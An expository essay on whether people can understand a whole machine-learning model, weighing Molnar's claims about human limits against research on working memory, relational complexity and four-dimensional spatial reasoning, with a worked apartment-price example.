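# Global model interpretability and the limits of human working memory

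## What does it mean to understand a whole model?

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that studies how people can understand trained models and their predictions. Researchers distinguish local interpretability, which means understanding why a model made one prediction or a few similar ones, from global interpretability, which means understanding how the model makes predictions over all its inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave a rejected loan application as an example of the local kind, since the applicant wants the reasons for a single decision. Their example of the global kind was galaxy formation, where a scientist wants to know which features matter in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) similarly distinguishes a model's overall decision logic from its specific decisions.

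Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025), has argued that global interpretability is usually unachievable because human memory and imagination are too limited for most models. To judge that argument, we need some idea of what a model consists of and what understanding all of it would involve.

### A model with three parameters

A trained model is a function f that takes the values of input variables, called features, and returns a prediction, f(x₁, x₂, …). Training adjusts the numbers inside f, called parameters, so that the predictions come close to the known answers in a set of example data.

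A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant called the intercept, to make a prediction. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether an apartment is larger than 80 square metres, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) describes all three as graphs whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry numbers from one operation to the next. Under this description, the three differ in which operations they use and how many.

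Take an invented linear model for the price of apartments:

predicted price in thousands = 50 + 4 × floor area in square metres − 15 × rooms

The model has two features, area and number of rooms. Its three parameters are an intercept of 50, a weight of 4 for area and a weight of −15 for rooms. For an apartment of 100 square metres with 4 rooms, the prediction is 50 + 400 − 60 = 390 thousand.

Anyone who can do that sum can work out the prediction for any apartment. It is a separate matter to know what the predictions look like across a whole market, because that depends on which apartments the market contains. Suppose there are five:

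| Apartment | Floor area (m²) | Rooms | Predicted price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 195 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 260 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 305 |
| D | 100 | 4 | 390 |
| E | 130 | 5 | 495 |

The predictions range from 195 to 495, with an average of 329. This distribution depends on both the formula and the apartments. For a block of two-room apartments of between 45 and 55 square metres, every prediction from the same formula would be between 200 and 240.

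The data also show which feature matters more. Apartments A and E differ by 90 square metres, which changes the prediction by 360, and by four rooms, which changes it by only 60. Area makes the larger difference here even though the weight for rooms, 15, is nearly four times the weight for area, 4. In *Interpretability*, a chapter from earlier editions of his book, Molnar therefore lists the data, the trained model and knowledge of the algorithm as what a person needs to explain a model's global output.

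### Why people want it

A model can predict well for bad reasons. In the *Introduction* to the 2025 edition, Molnar mentions an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. The flaw did not lower its accuracy on the test data, so nobody could have found it from that figure.

Finding such shortcuts is part of what Molnar, in *Goals of Interpretability*, calls improving the model. In his other example, a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma, even though asthma is a known risk factor. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, but the model had no feature that recorded this treatment. People also want to justify a model to others, as when the maker of a medical device has to show a regulator that the device's machine learning works as intended. Some also want to learn about the world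 from the model. Researchers who trained a model to predict almond yields, for instance, also used it to learn how fertiliser and other features affected the predicted yield.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that global understanding may matter most for science and for detecting bias, and local understanding for justifying a specific decision. But justification can also require global understanding, since the regulator in Molnar's example needs a justification of the whole device.

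### Levels of understanding

In the earlier editions, Molnar separated five levels at which a person might understand a model, each with its own question. He took the idea of comprehending a whole model at once from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which split transparency, meaning an understanding of how a model works, into three notions.

Simulatability, the strictest standard, requires that a person be able to take the input data and the parameters and, "in *reasonable* time", step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Lipton noted that this can refer to the size of the model or to the work behind one prediction, and the two can differ. A decision tree that splits in two at each of ten levels has 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. A person could trace one apartment through such a tree in a minute and still have no grasp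 of the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Because the inputs must make sense too, a model built on anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, however simple its formula.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

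Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, matched these notions to Molnar's levels:

| Molnar's level | Question | Lipton's notion | In the apartment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | How does the algorithm create the model? | Algorithmic transparency | How training arrived at 50, 4 and −15 |
| The whole model | How does the trained model make predictions? | Simulatability | The full formula and the apartments it applies to |
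| Parts of the model | How do parts of the model affect predictions? | Decomposability | The weight of −15 for rooms |
| One prediction | Why did the model make this prediction? | None of the three | 390 for apartment D, as 50 + 400 − 60 |
| A group of predictions | Why did the model make these predictions? | None of the three | The 200 to 240 range in the block of two-room apartments |

Honegger put the local levels under Lipton's separate category of post-hoc interpretability, which covers whatever people can extract from a trained model without necessarily learning how it works. Local questions are often easier. Molnar points out that the value of a house may depend on its size in a complicated way, but the relation may be close to a straight line around a particular house of 100 square metres.

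Simulatability and Molnar's whole-model level match less closely than they appear to in the table. Lipton's test is whether a person can carry out the model's calculation. Molnar's level also requires knowing which features are important, which of them interact (meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another), and how the predictions are distributed. Someone who can compute 390 for apartment D passes Lipton's test for the apartment model but may not know whether a typical prediction is nearer 200 or 500.

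Researchers still sort models by Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods and gave each a main type of interpretability: simulatability for decision trees, decomposability for linear models, and algorithmic transparency for nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past cases. These labels depend on the kind of model, but Lipton thought transparency depended on size, so that a deep tree or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

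### How a single weight can mislead

Since a whole model is hard to take in, people usually look at its parts, which in a linear model are the weights. The weight of −15 for rooms is the change in the prediction when the number of rooms goes up by one and the floor area stays the same. For example, dividing the 100 square metres of apartment D into five rooms instead of four lowers the prediction from 390 to 375, which is plausible if buyers prefer larger rooms. Someone who reads the weight quickly could misinterpret it as meaning that buyers dislike rooms.

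In the table of five apartments, though, no two have the same floor area. Apartments with more rooms are bigger, and their predicted prices are higher. A straight line fitted to the five predictions with rooms as the only feature rises by 73 per room. An extra room goes with 22 extra square metres on average, and each square metre adds 4 to the prediction, so the rise is 4 × 22 − 15 = 73. Both figures are correct, but −15 is the effect of an extra room when floor area stays the same, while +73 includes the extra floor area that usually comes with it. Molnar, using a similar house-price model, writes that the interpretation of one weight is "interlocked with all other weights".

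This happens with real sales. O'Reilly's *Regression and Prediction*, a chapter on statistics for data scientists, describes a linear model of house prices in King County in which each additional bedroom lowers the predicted price by about 52,000 dollars. Removing living area, finished basement area and bathrooms from the model changes the weight for bedrooms to about positive 27,000 dollars, because the number of bedrooms is now a proxy for the size of the house.

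*Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) treats such cases as errors of interpretation. Its example is a negative weight for having a family room. With total floor area held constant, a family room takes space from the rest of the house. An owner who builds one as an extension changes both features, so both weights count towards the prediction. In the apartment formula, an extension that adds one room of 20 square metres raises the prediction by 80 − 15 = 65.

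The sign can also depend on the form of the model. Rasmussen and Zuehlke, in *The Evaluation of Residential Living Space*, analysed 138 house sales in Tallahassee, Florida. In the usual kind of model, an extra bedroom at fixed floor area lowered the price by about 6 percent, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. They then added squared terms and an interaction, so the value of a bedroom could vary with the size of the house. For a house of average size with three bedrooms, the estimate was plus 5.4 percent, and the new model fitted the sales better. In Lipton's medical example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

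Understanding a whole model requires knowing how its parts combine as well as what each part does. Merry and colleagues imagine a health model in which one component computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. A person could understand both components and still not know whether the model adds the two factors, multiplies them or does something more complicated. In a linear model the combination is easy to explain, because the model just adds the parts together, and this is a large part of why people find linear models easy to understand.

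### Molnar's two claims about human limits

Molnar wrote in the earlier editions that global interpretability is "very difficult to achieve in practice" for two reasons. First, a model with more than "a handful of parameters or weights" is "unlikely to fit" in an average person's short-term memory. Second, a feature space with more than three dimensions is "simply inconceivable for humans". He argued that a person cannot really imagine a linear model with five features, because that would mean mentally drawing a hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane, in five-dimensional space.

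The apartment model meets both criteria. It has three parameters, and its predictions form a tilted plane in a plot with three axes, one for each of its two features and one for the price. Adding the building's age as a third feature would require a fourth axis.

The claim about memory is weaker than the claim about dimensions, which allows no exceptions. The memory claim is hedged, and "a handful" could mean four or seven. *Scope of Interpretability* has an older, even softer wording, that such a model "probably won't fit". Molnar cites no psychological research for either claim, although psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind and tested whether they can learn to reason about a fourth dimension.

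Even memorising a model's parameters would not be enough to understand it. Molnar's example is Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines separate evidence from each feature. With many hundreds of features, it would be too big for working memory, the limited store in which people keep and manipulate information for a few seconds. Someone who did learn all its weights still could not compute new predictions quickly. To judge how much each feature matters on average, they would also need to keep in mind the joint distribution of the features, or how often every combination of values occurs, which Molnar calls "an impossible task".

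Lipton did not specify how small a model has to be. He left "reasonable" time open and said only that human cognition narrows the range to several orders of magnitude. Honegger gave figures for a person of normal cognition, though he did not test them on anyone: a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree with two levels of questions and four end points. By his standard, the apartment formula is about as large as a linear model can get and still be understood.

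Molnar takes much the same view in his 2025 edition. In the chapter *Methods Overview*, he distinguishes models that are entirely interpretable, models with interpretable parts and models with interpretable predictions. He would use "entirely interpretable", "if at all", only for the simplest cases, such as very short trees or linear regressions with very few features. A regression with hundreds of features still has weights that a person can read one by one. He sees "no chance" that people can follow a neural network's exact path from input to prediction, since one prediction can take millions of multiplications.

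The discussion so far assumes that understanding a whole model means holding all of it in mind at once, but Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable if someone can give a checked explanation of every part and of every step in which parts combine, up to the whole model. A person can build the explanation in stages. Once they have established that several operations together produce a U-shaped curve of risk over age, later steps can refer to the curve instead of the operations. Only one step has to fit in memory at a time, and a step can be much smaller than the model. Merry and colleagues fully explained PREDICT, a model that New Zealand clinicians use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. A sparse neural network may meet their standard while a large regression may not.

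## How many things can a person hold in mind at once?

Molnar's claim about memory depends on how many separate things a person can keep in mind. So do the staged explanations of Merry and colleagues, because each step still has to fit in memory. Psychologists have proposed two well-known answers, seven and four, based on experiments with digits, words and coloured squares. Whether either number applies to a model depends on what the experimenters counted and what they prevented people from doing.

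### Miller's seven

The number seven comes from the Harvard psychologist George Miller. Miller (1956) reviewed two largely unrelated kinds of experiment in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

The better-known kind of experiment measures memory span. An experimenter reads out a list and the listener repeats it in order. Most adults manage about seven decimal digits. People remembered about nine binary digits and about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, so the span depended much more on the number of items than on the information in them. Miller had expected the limit to be a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is what a person needs to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23. With a limit of 23 bits, people would remember only two or three of the words, which carry about 10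 bits each, but about 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each.

Miller called the items chunks, meaning units that a person has learned to treat as one thing. Most people cannot repeat the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. Someone who splits them into threes and replaces each group with its base-eight digit (101 is 5, 000 is 0, 100 is 4) has to remember only 504716. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in codes like this. He could already remember 12 base-eight digits, and with groups of three he could repeat 36 binary digits, which is the same 12 chunks. With longer groups he reached about 40. Other people, who studied the codes for five or ten minutes, improved less than their memory for base-eight digits had predicted. Miller thought the translation has to become almost automatic, or people lose the next group while they are still translating the last.

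The other kind of experiment tests judgement. When listeners had to name single tones that differed only in pitch, they could tell about six apart without error. The figure was about five for loudness, four for saltiness and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. This limit does behave like an amount of information, averaging 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. For brightness it was 2.3 bits, so someone reading a chart that shows a feature's value by brightness could probably name only about five shades reliably. People can identify more things when the things differ in several ways. With tones that varied along six dimensions, listeners could identify about 150 kinds, but they judged each dimension less accurately than they would have on its own.

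Miller suspected that the match between the two sevens was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His paper began as a lecture that he was reluctant to give, and he used the number to join two separate lines of research into one story. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, printed an email in which Miller recalled knowing in 1954 that people can keep only about four items from a running list. Miller wrote that he was "stuck with 7" because of the results on judgement.

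### Cowan's four

The psychologist Nelson Cowan thought that seven was too high because people in span tests silently rehearse part of the list and group the digits as they hear them. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) therefore looked for experiments in which each item was very probably one chunk. The items had to be familiar and unrelated, and people must have had no chance to combine them. The display had to disappear before people answered, so that they couldn't look again. He also left out tasks in which people had to store intermediate results alongside the items.

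One way to prevent grouping is to show too much at once. George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People could report about four letters, whatever the size and arrangement of the array. Luck and Vogel showed coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then asked whether one had changed colour. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. In another version, the objects were bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap. People remembered all four attributes of a bar as easily as any one of them, so the limit was on the number of objects rather than attributes.

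Researchers also measure capacity by blocking silent rehearsal, having people repeat a word such as "the" while they listen. From nine studies of this kind, Cowan derived 17 estimates of capacity, 16 of which fell between three and five items. In an experiment of his own, adults played a rhyming game while ignoring a voice reading digits. When the game stopped without warning, they could put about 3.5 digits in the right places, however long the list had been. When they had paid attention to the voice, they managed 5.4. Similarly, the time people need to count dots barely increases up to four dots, then rises steeply.

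Cowan concluded that groups of adults hold three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. A few results were lower. People held about two proverbs in one study and 2.7 components of Chinese characters in another, and Cowan could explain these only tentatively.

Other psychologists disputed both the number and the idea of a single limit. Some held that time limits memory, and that people keep roughly as much as they can say to themselves in two seconds. *The magical number 4 in vision* (2001) argued that the limits in visual tasks are distinct from those in other memory tasks. If so, Cowan's fours could be partly a coincidence, like Miller's sevens. In a commentary printed with Cowan's article, Jerwen Jou argued that four items held in attention together should all be available immediately, but it is well established that checking whether something belongs to a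 memorised set takes steadily longer with each item in the set. Jou suggested that four might be a comfortable working range rather than the maximum. Taatgen, in *Dispelling the magic*, objected that a theory of memory has to explain a limit on unrelated items, so psychologists should not use that limit as an explanation.

Someone judging a model can use a measured memory limit without knowing its cause, as long as reading the model resembles the tasks psychologists used to measure the limit. It usually doesn't, because a printed formula stays in view and a person who runs a model in their head has to store intermediate results. Cowan excluded both situations from his estimate of the limit.

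### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what a limit of four items means. On one view, working memory has a fixed number of slots, and an item either gets a slot or does not. On the other, it is a resource that people can spread over any number of items, but each extra item makes their memory of the others less precise. Cowan wrote in 2015 that researchers were debating this question. He traced the recent research to a 2008 article by Zhang and Luck, and cited a 2014 review by Ma, Husain and Bays for the idea that the resource can be spread too thinly to be useful. He still thought adults were severely limited, to about three items, when they had to attend to all of them at once.

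On the slot view, someone who tries to remember the weights of eight features keeps about four and loses the others. On the shared-resource view, the person may keep a rough idea of all eight, for example that floor area counts for a lot and the age of the building for a little. That might be enough to rank the features, but it would not be enough to compute a price. If the resource view is right, a person's knowledge of a model becomes vaguer as the model grows, and there is no particular number of parameters at which the model stops fitting in memory.

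### Storing things and relating them

A person can remember several facts and still be unable to see how they combine. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argued that storing information for later is partly separate from using it to reach a decision. They proposed that the limit on reasoning is relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to consider together in the hardest step of a task.

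Halford, Wilson and Phillips use the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, but matters more when you have plenty of money, the relation has three. If hunger also makes you spend more, except when you are really poor, it has four, and you cannot describe the effect of one factor without mentioning the others. They concluded from earlier experiments that adults can handle about one four-variable relation at a time, which they called a soft limit.

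The amount of material matters less than how many relationships a person has to keep track of at once. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but it is very hard to understand because the reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time.

People get around the limit by segmentation, which breaks a task into steps done one after another, and by conceptual chunking, which collapses several variables into one. Chunking reduces the load but makes some of the relations between those variables inaccessible. The number of steps in a task has little effect on the load at any moment. For example, counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each step is easy.

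Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation were loopholes, since the authors could use them to explain away any result that did not fit. In reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* pointed to a rule that limits this freedom, which is that people have to consider interacting variables jointly because each one changes the effect of the others. Chalmers and McGonigle thought the theory implied that ordering eight things requires a relation between eight variables. The authors answered that a person can insert the things one at a time, so that no single decision involves more than three.

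John Sweller, who had found in his own experiments that the number of interacting variables predicts difficulty well, argued that two problems with the same formal structure must be equally complex. The authors disagreed, using this puzzle as an example: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Numbering the days from Sunday as 1 gives the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. The puzzle is harder than the equation because people have learned the steps for solving equations but have to work out the steps for the puzzle. Relational complexity therefore depends on the method a person uses as well as on the problem, and researchers have to identify that method before they can predict how hard a task will be. Pascual-Leone's objection still has some force where nobody has done this.

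### Thirty academics and their bar graphs

Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* by asking people to interpret statistical interactions, a task that is difficult to break into steps. These interactions are like those between the features of a model. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data.

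Each problem had a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic and an incomplete description. The participant had to choose the wording that matched the graph. Every variable had two values. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, a further variable, such as whether the cake has icing, would change how much the flavour affects that preference.

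Graphs of higher-order interactions need more bars, so people might do worse on them just because there is more to read. To control for this, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, which also take eight bars. They compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions in the same way, and kept the amount of text about equal.

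Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Participants' confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex, according to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the University of Queensland's press release about the study. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

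The participants could probably see the graphs the whole time. The press release mentions "an accompanying set of bar graphs" that they used to complete the descriptions, and the comment about going back also suggests the material was still there. If so, forgetting the data cannot explain why they failed, although they still had to keep track of the parts they had already worked out.

The result may depend on the type of graph. Ali, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield, recorded people thinking aloud as they tried to understand graphs of three variables. A significant proportion of those with line graphs misread them or could not interpret them, while those with bar graphs did not make these errors. Three variables can therefore be too many on a poor graph, and a better display than a bar graph might make four variables easier to understand.

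The 1998 and 2005 papers also count variables differently. In the restaurant example, the outcome counts as a variable, so three factors and a restaurant make four. In the experiment, a four-way interaction counts as four variables, and the outcome, the height of the bars, is not counted. The difference matters less if one counts only a model's features, because both papers then suggest that an experienced person can relate three interacting features to a prediction and that a fourth is at or just beyond the limit.

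### Running a model with eight features

Suppose someone hears a linear model with eight features read out once and then has to compute a prediction for an apartment mentally. They must keep track of the model's nine parameters (eight weights and an intercept), the apartment's eight feature values, and a running total. That makes 18 numbers, more than four times Cowan's limit and more than twice Miller's. For this task, Molnar is right that a model with more than a handful of parameters will not fit in working memory.

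By the same count, though, the apartment formula from the previous section requires six numbers: three parameters, two feature values and a running total. That is also more than four, but the calculation is easy with the formula on the page because a person needs only the total and the numbers in the current step at any moment. They multiply one weight by one value, add the product to the total and then forget the product.

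Calculating a linear model's output one step at a time is an example of segmentation. Halford, Wilson and Phillips treat an operation such as 4 × 100 = 400 as a relation between three variables, two inputs and a result. A linear model with eight features takes eight multiplications and eight additions, none of which involves more than three variables. A model with 800 features would take 1,600 such steps. Almost anyone would get bored or make a mistake, but no step would involve more variables than before. Without paper, the task is harder than the steps alone suggest, because people have to keep updating what they remember. Cowan noted that tasks with constant updating, such as comparing each item in a series with the one three places earlier, are difficult even though they involve only three items.

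Interactions add a different kind of difficulty, because the effect of one feature then depends on another. If the apartment formula gains a term that adds 10 thousand for a balcony, the reader has one more fact to learn, and the effects of floor area and rooms don't change. Suppose the formula instead gains three terms, in thousands: −10 for being on the top floor, +5 for having a lift, and a further +20 for having both. The top floor then lowers the price by 10 thousand in a building without a lift and raises it by 10 thousand in a building with one. A lift adds 5 thousand on the lower floors and 25 thousand on the top floor.

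The interaction term has a single parameter, like the balcony term. It also adds very little work for someone computing the price of one apartment, who just has to add 20 or not. But nobody can now say what a lift is worth without asking which floor the apartment is on. The extra cost falls on the person who wants to know what the features do, and it grows quickly when more features interact:

| Yes-or-no features that all interact | Combinations of values | Different effects that one feature can have | Performance in the 2005 experiment |
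|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Used in pairs, for comparison with three-way problems |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | Better than with four |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | Significantly slower and less accurate than with three |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | No better than chance |

In an additive model with five yes-or-no features, each feature has one effect, so a reader has five effects to learn. If all five interact, a single feature can have 16 different effects, one for each combination of the other four.

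### Do paper, practice and expertise remove the limit?

Writing things down largely removes the limit on storage. It can also help people relate things, if it lets them take the relations one at a time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe children who work out an order from pairs, such as a is greater than b and b is greater than c. The children do much better when they can line up blocks as each pair arrives than when they have to combine the pairs in their heads. A plot can do something similar for the lift example, with one panel for buildings with a lift and one for buildings without. Each panel shows one simple effect, although the reader still has to compare the panels to see the interaction.

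Even a five-way interaction can be calculated in steps. When all the features are yes-or-no, its size is a sum of 32 predictions, half of them with a minus sign, so anyone with a pencil and enough time can compute it. The participants in the 2005 experiment instead had to describe the pattern in words. Paper helps much less with that, assuming they had the graphs in front of them.

Practice mostly makes chunks larger. Cowan cites research by Gobet and Simon in which expert chess players had larger chunks than weaker players, but not more of them. A graduate student who spent months on Luck and Vogel's memory tasks reached a capacity of about six items, a small gain for so much work. The participants in the 2005 experiment were already used to reading interactions, but they still failed when an interaction involved five variables.

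Large chunks can still make a model much easier to hold in mind. An estate agent may already think of a top-floor apartment without a lift as one familiar kind of property, so the interaction in the example is a single fact about that kind of apartment. Cowan expected that a chunk formed on the spot can combine only about four items, because the person has to attend to all of them together. He also expected that people can enlarge existing chunks little by little, with no obvious upper limit. The staged explanations of Merry and colleagues use the same principle by replacing several operations with a single curve.

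However, chunking has drawbacks. To say how installing a lift would change the price, the agent has to split the chunk back into its parts. The chunk also comes from the agent's experience of the housing market, not from the model, so it could make anything unusual the model has learned about top floors harder to notice. Learning chunks from the model itself can avoid this problem, but it takes time, and retraining the model may change its parameters.

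### Which number applies to models?

There is little reason to apply the limit of seven items to models. It describes how many digits people can repeat when they are free to rehearse and group them, and even then they can repeat only about five unrelated words. Cowan's limit of four is relevant when someone has to remember unfamiliar, unrelated parameters without seeing them. It supports Molnar's "handful", but only for this task, which few users of a model need to perform. It is a weak reason to cap a model at four parameters, since a person with the formula on paper can work through many more.

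The best-supported estimate is that a person can consider three interacting features of a model together, or perhaps four, while looking at the data. This estimate is based mainly on one experiment in which 30 people read graphs of invented data, so experiments in which people predict the output of actual models are better evidence where they exist. The limit applies only to features that interact, so a model with 20 features may stay within it if no more than three of them interact at a time.

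## Can people picture more than three dimensions?

Molnar also thinks nobody can picture how a model's predictions vary across all inputs at once beyond three dimensions. Someone who can work through the model's formula on paper may still have no such picture. Psychologists have used virtual mazes and shapes to test whether people can get used to a fourth dimension. Some people did surprisingly well, but it is less clear that they were picturing anything, or that a person needs a picture to understand a model.

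### One more dimension than the number of features

A graph of a model's predictions has one axis for each feature and one for the prediction, so graphing a model with p features takes p + 1 dimensions. For a linear model with one feature, the graph is a straight line on a page. With two features, as in the apartment formula, it is a tilted plane in three dimensions. With five, it is a hyperplane in six dimensions, which nobody can draw.

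Molnar counts only the features as dimensions, not the prediction. *Scope of Interpretability* places the hyperplane of a five-feature model "in the 5-dimensional feature space". His limit of three dimensions also refers to the feature space, so it would allow three features. But a graph of the predictions also needs an axis for the prediction, so two features already fill three dimensions.

Molnar's count does fit another kind of picture, which has an axis for each feature but none for the price. Suppose the apartment formula also subtracts 1 thousand for each year of the building's age. In a space with axes for floor area, rooms and age, all the apartments with a predicted price of 390 thousand lie on one flat plane, and those at 400 thousand lie on a parallel plane. Someone who imagines a stack of these planes, each labelled with its price, has pictured a model with three features. With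 five features, each price would have its own hyperplane in five-dimensional space. Ordinary pictures can show at most two or three features, depending on whether the price has its own axis.

### Finding the way through a four-dimensional maze

A fourth spatial dimension would be a direction at right angles to the three familiar ones. Nobody can build an object that extends in it, but a computer can calculate how one would look by projecting it or slicing it. Projection produces something like a shadow, just as a drawing of a cube is a flat projection of a solid. Slicing shows one three-dimensional cross-section at a time.

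In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) used projection to draw four-dimensional mazes on an ordinary computer screen. Five adults played at home over several weeks. In each maze, they followed a winding corridor to its end and then pointed back to the start, which they could no longer see. The corridor had four straight stretches, each along a different dimension and three to six units long. The researchers called the two directions of the fourth dimension hot and cold and marked them in red and blue. After each maze, the program showed the players their error in degrees.

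Someone who points at random will be off by 90 degrees on average. But a player can do much better without understanding the fourth dimension, by ignoring one stretch and treating the rest as an ordinary three-dimensional problem. If all four stretches are equally long, the error is only 30 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player who followed this strategy perfectly, and its average error was 28 degrees.

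Four of the five people beat the simulated player. Their average errors over their last ten mazes ranged from 8 to 17 degrees, and two of them did at least as well as they had in their last ten three-dimensional mazes. The fifth person gave up after about 160 mazes with an average error of 28 degrees, no better than the simulation. One of the successful players began at chance, reached an error of about 46 degrees within 20 mazes and stayed there for more than 100 mazes before improving to 16 degrees.

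Not everyone learns to picture a four-dimensional space. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, a web page about the lab's earlier research, describes a four-dimensional virtual building with 18 rooms. People quickly got faster at returning to the home room after finding a yellow box. In a harder test, they had to estimate the direction and distance of the home room after a series of turns. Everyone improved, but only two people took every kind of four-dimensional rotation into account. Finding the way home is weaker evidence that someone can picture the space than estimating direction and distance, because a person can learn which room leads to which without knowing where any of them are.

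Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, review a similar experiment by Miwa and colleagues. Twelve people had up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, which has eight cubes as its sides. They saw it in a three-dimensional projection and then had to navigate between checkpoints around it. One dropped out, three did poorly and eight reached at least 70 percent of the checkpoints correctly.

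### Judging four-dimensional shapes

Other experiments tested whether people could judge the geometry of an object. Ogmen and colleagues describe one by Ambinder and colleagues, in which four adults watched successive slices of four-dimensional tetrahedra, the counterparts of triangular pyramids. They judged the distance between two corners, or an angle, without feedback. The true values accounted for 29 to 81 percent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. In *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality*, Wang (2009) tested one experienced observer, who could judge such distances from projections as well as slices, and without controlling the object's movement.

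However, a distance has only one dimension, even between points in a four-dimensional space. Wang therefore asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. The hypervolume of a box is the product of its four side lengths. The participants watched rotating objects and again got no feedback. According to Ogmen and colleagues, their estimates correlated significantly with the true hypervolumes.

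Motion can also reveal an object's shape. A rotating wire cube looks rigid even though its image on the retina keeps changing, because the viewer interprets the image as a solid object. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen, Ogmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also works in four dimensions. They showed six students pairs of distorted wire cubes or hypercubes in a virtual reality headset. The students had three seconds to pick which object in each pair was rigid and which changed shape as it turned. The researchers excluded one student who scored 55 percent, close to guessing. The other five, who may have included the one participant who was also an author, scored between 65 and 83 percent from a fixed viewpoint and between 90 and 100 percent when moving their heads changed the view.

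These scores combine cubes and hypercubes. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two, but with five people they could easily have missed one. They also concluded that people responded equally fast to both, although reaction times differed significantly when people could move their heads. The changes of shape included shearing along an ordinary axis, such as left to right, which people might have noticed without reconstructing a four-dimensional object.

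*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, suggests that people's skill at picturing four-dimensional objects is partly specific to the object. In its pilot experiment, people looked at flat images of four-dimensional block shapes and judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images of each other. With new shapes each time and no feedback, they did little better than chance. They did better with feedback, and with a single familiar shape they were almost always right, even without feedback. They could have learned what that shape looks like from various angles without learning anything general about four dimensions.

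### Did they need a fourth dimension?

The main objection to these experiments is that people could have solved the tasks with arithmetic or ordinary three-dimensional cues. Wang raised it against the maze experiment. A player who counts the units in each stretch has four numbers that together give the position of the start. Aflalo and Graziano had already argued in 2008 that no simple trick would solve the mazes, because turning at every bend mixes the dimensions. A stretch that was in front may end up to the left, below or in the cold direction. But a right-angle turn only swaps two of the four numbers and reverses the sign of one, so a patient player could also track the turns by rule.

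Miwa and colleagues' second test has a similar shortcut. They gave each side of a hypercube a different colour and asked, for example, which colour was opposite green. Seven of the 12 people they recruited scored at least 70 percent. Each side of a hypercube touches six of the other seven, so the side opposite green is the only one that green doesn't touch. Someone who learns from the views which colours touch can answer by elimination.

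Hypervolume seems harder to estimate without a four-dimensional representation, but Andrew Frank and Wang debated in print whether one is required. Shapes with more hypervolume may tend to look bigger on the screen. Ambinder and colleagues addressed the objection that their participants might have used algebra. They concluded that the participants had relied on visual imagery, though the images were primitive and did not last.

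The disagreement is partly about what counts as a four-dimensional representation. Wang and Street (2013), in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, would accept any performance above chance on a new shortcut or spatial reasoning task as evidence, even if people make large errors or store each dimension separately. By that standard, the experiments show that people can represent four dimensions. But Molnar's claim is about what people can picture, and someone who stores each dimension separately has something closer to a list of coordinates than a picture.

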